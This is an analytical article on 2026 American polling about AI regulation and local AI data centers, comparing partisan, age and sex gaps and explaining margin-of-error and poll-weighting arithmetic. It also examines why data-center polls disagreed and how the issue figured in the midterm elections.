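In February, a Vanderbilt University poll found Republicans slightly more in favor of regulating AI than Democrats, Axios reported in *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. Most other polls found Democrats more worried, more in favor of regulation, or both.

| Question, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI is moving too quickly (Fox, Jan.) | 64% | 54% | D +10 |
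| Favor regulating AI (Vanderbilt, Feb.) | 56% | 61% | R +5 |
| Want significant regulation (Verasight, April) | 65% | 54% | D +11 |
| Require independent safety review (Verasight, June) | 91% | 87% | D +4 |
| Companies should slow down or stop (CBS, Sept.) | 68% | 41% | D +27 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, Sept.) | 76% | 54% | D +22 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Economist, Oct.) | 82% | 59% | D +23 |
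| Government does too little on AI (USC, Oct.) | 86% | 68% | D +18 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC, Oct.) | 40% | 24% | D +16 |

Chance could explain Vanderbilt's Republican lead. The poll had 1,032 respondents, so perhaps 350 in each party. For a group of 350, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/350), or about 5.2 points. Because both groups have that error, the margin for the gap between them is √(5.2² + 5.2²), or about 7.4 points. The actual gap was 5 points. Vanderbilt's published margin for the whole sample is a bit wider than the simple formula gives, presumably because of weighting, and the same adjustment would raise 7.4 to about 8.5. The result is compatible with a small Democratic lead.

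Vanderbilt's result is harder to reconcile with the 11-point Democratic lead that Verasight found two months later. If a third of Verasight's sample belonged to each party, the margin of error on its gap is about 4.5 points before weighting. The two polls' gaps differ by 16 points, and the margin of error on that difference is √(8.5² + 4.5²), or a little under 10 points. Timing doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since Fox found Democrats more worried about AI's pace a month before Vanderbilt's poll.

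That leaves wording as the most likely explanation. Verasight asked who wants *significant* regulation. Axios doesn't quote Vanderbilt's question, and it describes the result both as support for regulating AI and as support for regulating technology companies. A Republican who dislikes Silicon Valley might readily support regulating technology companies. AIPI's June poll showed that wording can reverse the party gap even among the same respondents. A question about whether the government does too little is also partly about the Trump administration, which Democrats have other reasons to criticize. The parties nearly agreed when Verasight asked about a specific safety rule without mentioning politicians.

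The gap between the parties on the pace of AI was 10 points in January and more than 20 in the fall. In between, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and Democrats made it an election issue, so people may have been following their parties. But no two of these polls asked the same question, and AP-NORC counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

Morris's habit of doubling a poll's margin of error is useful here, although he was talking about whole polls. The margin of error on a gap between two groups of 350 is 7.4 points, which doubles to about 15. The three gaps on pace from the fall would exceed that, but Fox's 10-point gap in January would not.

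In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their own household, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). The poll surveyed 4,531 adults, enough to make the party gap convincing. The article notes that Democrats attract more college graduates, but education doesn't seem to explain the gap, because graduates in Verasight's April survey were more likely than people with a high school education or less to think AI's benefits outweigh its harms (54% to 43%).

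### Age, sex and AI use

Concern about AI has grown fastest among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same as in 2023, but the share among people under 30 rose from 42% to 55% over those three years. In the ABC poll, 65% of that age group said AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

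Young people don't want AI regulation more than older people do. In the USC survey, 74% of Gen Z and Millennials said the government does too little to regulate AI, compared with 79% of older generations. In the Vanderbilt poll, 56% of people under 30 and 58% of those 65 and older favored regulation. That gap is too small to be meaningful in a poll of that size, since a group of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points. Disliking AI and wanting the government to regulate it are separate opinions, so a crosstab on one is poor evidence about the other.

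Women are more skeptical than men about what AI will do for them. In Verasight's April survey, 45% of women and 57% of men expected AI to improve their daily lives. They barely differed on unemployment, which 80% of women and 76% of men expected AI to increase.

Familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people more comfortable with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that 70% of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, but the share who think it does more harm than good also grew. In the USC survey, 73% of daily users said the government does too little to regulate AI, compared with 84% of people who use it less than monthly and 76% of those who never use it.

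These differences are small enough to ease one worry about online polls, that the people who take them are unusually comfortable with technology. If a sample had ten percentage points too many daily users, it would understate the demand for regulation by only about half a point. This assumes that daily users who take surveys think like those who don't.

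## Deciding how far a new poll should change one's mind

Most of the opening item in Morris's roundup of September 20, 2026, is about one election poll. The Cook Political Report, which rates congressional races, had surveyed 1,052 likely voters in the 37 House districts it considers competitive. Democrats led by 2 points in districts that Trump had won by an average of 4.8 points in 2024, a swing of 6.8 points. Statistical forecasters expected a bigger Democratic win, and Morris's paying subscribers wanted to know how to reconcile the forecasts with the poll.

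Morris tells readers to treat the poll like any other, as one survey with sampling error and perhaps a bias in who responded. He collected all 13 nonpartisan polls of those districts that FiftyPlusOne had on file. They came from nine pollsters and showed an average swing of 11.7 points toward the Democrats. He then averaged the two readings, giving more weight to the less uncertain one.

Morris measures uncertainty with the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the truth. A margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. He weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. He put the standard error at 2.2 points for the 13 polls together and 4.5 for Cook's poll, so the weights are 1/2.2² = 0.207 and 1/4.5² = 0.049. The weighted average is (0.207 × 11.7 + 0.049 × 6.8) / 0.256, or about 10.8 points, and its standard error is 1/√0.256, or about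 2.0.

So someone who believed in a swing of 11.7 points should move by less than a point after seeing Cook's 6.8. The method is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. (Morris says the district polls deserve about six times Cook's weight, but the standard errors he uses make it about four.)

He calls this a good start, because the two sets of polls also differed in other ways. Cook asked which party people would vote for, and Morris had shown a week earlier that Democrats typically do better when the pollster names the candidates. Some of the districts with independent polls are also held by Democrats even though Trump won them by double digits. So some of the gap may not be due to chance, and the formula can't correct for that.

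### An illustration with data centers

Morris is not known to have applied this method to a poll about AI, but the arithmetic is the same. To use invented numbers, suppose earlier polls suggest that 65% of people oppose a data center near their home, with a standard error of 4 points, and a new poll finds 71% opposed, with a standard error of 3. The weights are 1/16 and 1/9, which give a new estimate of about 68.8% and a standard error of 2.4. The estimate moves almost two-thirds of the way to the new poll because this time the new poll has the smaller standard error.

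A standard error of 3 points is in line with Morris's practice of doubling published margins of error. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone would give a result of 71% a standard error of about 1.4 points, which doubles to nearly 3. He made a similar allowance for Cook's poll. In a simple random sample the size of Cook's, chance alone would give the Democrats' lead a standard error of about 3 points, and he used 4.5 to cover weighting and any consistent lean in the pollsters' methods.

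Pollsters can also share a mistake, such as interviewing too few people who dislike technology. Morris mentions this kind of error but leaves it out of his calculation. Suppose 2 points of each standard error in the illustration come from a shared source. The combined standard error is then about 2.7 instead of 2.4, and more polls could not bring it below 2.

### What the 11% measures

The roundup's subtitle reports that "just 11%" of Americans want an AI data center in their town, without naming the pollster or giving the answer options. The roundup covers data from the previous seven days. At least two data-center polls came out that week, but neither pollster's summary contains the figure. One, an AP-NORC poll of 3,424 adults, asked about limits on new data centers (Labow 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). About six in ten supported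 limiting their number (Ramakrishnan and Sanders 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). In the other, by the progressive research project Navigator, 58% of respondents opposed a data center in their community, but even in the groups listed as most opposed, about a quarter were in favor (Boudreau 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

The word "just" suggests that Morris considers 11% low. It is low, but it isn't surprising compared with two other polls, and it doesn't mean that the other 89% are opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 14% supported new data centers in their area, 61% opposed them, and 25% neither supported nor opposed them. In an October CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*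 (2026), 13% supported one nearby and 63% didn't want one.

### Why the polls disagree

Other pollsters got very different results. Gallup found that 71% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their local area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI labs, found 38% in favor of one near their home and 34% against, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.

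Averaging those two polls would be a mistake. If each had a standard error of 3 points, the formula would put opposition at 52.5%, with a standard error of only 2.1. That estimate is far from both readings but looks more precise than either. The formula doesn't account for how far apart the readings are, so it helps to check that first. The standard error of the difference between these two polls would be √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The actual difference is 37 points, nearly nine times as large. In Morris's example, the readings were 4.9 points apart and the standard error of the difference was 5.0, so it was reasonable to combine them.

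The table compares these polls with two others. One is a Harvard/MIT survey described in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). The other is a survey by the firm Public First, from ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). The last column leaves out everyone who didn't take a side.

| Poll, 2026 | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure | Opposed, of those taking a side |
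|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, early March | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Annenberg, Feb.–March | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Harvard/MIT, published April | 32% | 40% | 28% | 44% |
| Milltown, May | 34% | 38% | 28% | 47% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
| Public First/ITIF, published August | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |
| CNBC, published October | 63% | 13% | 24% | 83% |

The answer options seem to explain nearly all of the difference between Gallup and Annenberg. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates its spring survey to February 17 through March 20, a period that includes Gallup's interviews. Gallup found 22 points more opposition, but almost everyone in its poll took a side, while 30% of Annenberg's respondents said neither. Among people who did take a side, opposition was 72% in Gallup's poll and 70% in Annenberg's. This explanation assumes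 that people in the middle would split the way everyone else did if pressed, but the two polls probably describe the same public opinion.

Offering a more attractive middle option lowers opposition further. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 42% of registered voters said data centers have benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Only 29% said communities should limit construction, and 14% said communities should support it. ARI advocates AI regulation, and the most popular answer is close to its own position. That answer also leaves open whether the data center should be built, so someone who picked it could easily have told Gallup that they were opposed.

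Milltown's result is harder to explain. The date doesn't explain it, since the firm interviewed people in May, between Annenberg's two surveys, and opposition would have had to fall sharply and then jump. Neutral answers don't explain it either, because only 47% of those who took a side were opposed. Milltown's work for AI labs is a reason for caution, but the Harvard/MIT survey, which a Harvard researcher oversaw, had almost the same result.

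Milltown recruited its 6,872 registered voters from online panels and interviewed extra people in five states with data-center projects. It reports a margin of error of 3 points, compared with about 1.2 for a simple random sample of that size, which suggests heavy weighting. Bogus respondents could also have raised support for both a local data center and the temporary construction ban that 49% of Milltown's respondents favored. But online recruitment can't fully explain why Milltown's result differs from Gallup's, because YouGov also recruits online, and its *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) describes a late-August result much closer to Gallup's.

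The context of the question may matter. The Harvard/MIT survey also asked about car factories, e-commerce warehouses and petrochemical plants, and data centers may sound harmless next to a petrochemical plant. But data centers got the least support of the ten local developments that Public First compared. Gallup's survey asked about nuclear power plants, which 53% opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Milltown and Harvard/MIT remain unusual, and are best treated as a reason to be less certain about the level of opposition.

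### How fast opinion has changed

Differences between pollsters matter less for measuring change, as long as each pollster repeats its own question. Opposition in Annenberg's survey rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the margin for the change is about 5. Morris would double that to about 10, but a 12-point rise is still more than chance would usually produce. Navigator recorded a bigger rise over a longer period, from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), support for building data centers across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026.

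Polls on this subject therefore go out of date quickly, which Morris's calculation for Cook doesn't account for. One way to allow for this is to add the possible change in opinion to the older polls' uncertainty. If the 65% in the illustration came from polls four months old, and opinion could easily have moved 12 points since then, their standard error as an estimate of current opinion would be √(4² + 12²), or about 12.6. The new poll would then get about 95% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 70.7%.

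Later polls don't show opposition continuing to climb at that rate. CNBC found 63% opposed in October, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives a lower figure for late November. Because the two polls come from different pollsters, the lower figure is not good evidence of a decline.

The crosstabs are less consistent than the toplines. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of adults under 30 were opposed, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. Navigator instead lists people 55 and over among the most opposed groups, at 63%. These results disagree too much to support an argument based on the age gap. The party results are more consistent. Democrats were more opposed than Republicans in the Annenberg, Navigator and CNBC polls, and a majority of Republicans were also opposed in the first two.

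Many people also have opinions on data centers without knowing much about them. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that many people are unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few claim to know a lot about them. These opinions may be the non-attitudes that Morris and Grossmann discussed. If so, a campaign or a bad local experience could change them quickly, and may already have done so.

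In the YouGov poll, nearly two-thirds opposed local construction, while 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country. That gap gives some support to the usual explanation for local opposition, which is that people want data centers built somewhere else. Climate Power's *Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) calls voters "data center NIMBYs", from "not in my backyard". But 51% is still a large share of the public to object to the whole buildout. In America Is All In's *AI Data Centers Research* (2026), only 8% favored building data centers close to where people live but not near their own community, while 52% didn't want them close to where people live at all. That question doesn't measure opinion on building in remote places, which many of the 52% might accept.

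### Whether people vote on it

None of these polls measures salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others. In Navigator's September poll, 16% named AI as a priority for the president and Congress. That was up from 7% in December, but far behind inflation and the cost of living at 60%, jobs and the economy at 44%, and health care at 38%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so people could choose several issues, and 84% still left AI out. Blue Rose Research also found that AI ranked low among the issues it tracked but was rising faster than any other.

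Morris is not known to have said, before or after the November 2026 midterms, how much AI affected the vote. Strength In Numbers' *Sitemap* (2026) lists his posts for the year through mid-September, and no title mentions AI or data centers. Many of the posts are about prices, immigration, the war with Iran and Trump's approval rating.

Other people drew opposite conclusions from the election. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters sided with opponents of data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. *Blue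 Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes hatred of data centers as the main lesson of a large Democratic victory. Rasmussen Reports also claims that the issue had a "huge impact", but its 57% figure measures only which side people take.

Both sets of results can be right. People can vote against data centers on a ballot measure without caring much about the subject. In a race for Congress, they have one vote for every issue, and prices or Trump will usually matter more to them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who discussed the results with Buchanan, said that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the places that passed restrictions. When both parties' voters agree on an issue, they have little reason to switch parties over it unless the candidates disagree. Navigator also found that many people trust neither party to handle AI and data centers.

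The 40 contests are strong evidence about those communities but weaker evidence about the country, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project. The preference for the status quo that Morris mentioned to Grossmann would also have helped the opponents of data centers. But the opponents won almost everywhere despite the campaigns, which Grossmann had warned can shrink early majorities.

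The 1% has limits too, because it comes from a question about what drove people's votes. It would miss someone who blamed data centers for a higher electricity bill and answered "cost of living". In a June survey that Verasight ran separately from its poll with Morris, *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if someone proposed a data center nearby, more than twice the share who mentioned jobs.

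Politicians seem to have taken the opposition seriously. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, said Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, though he admitted he hadn't seen their internal polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their results are little evidence of whether the change helped.
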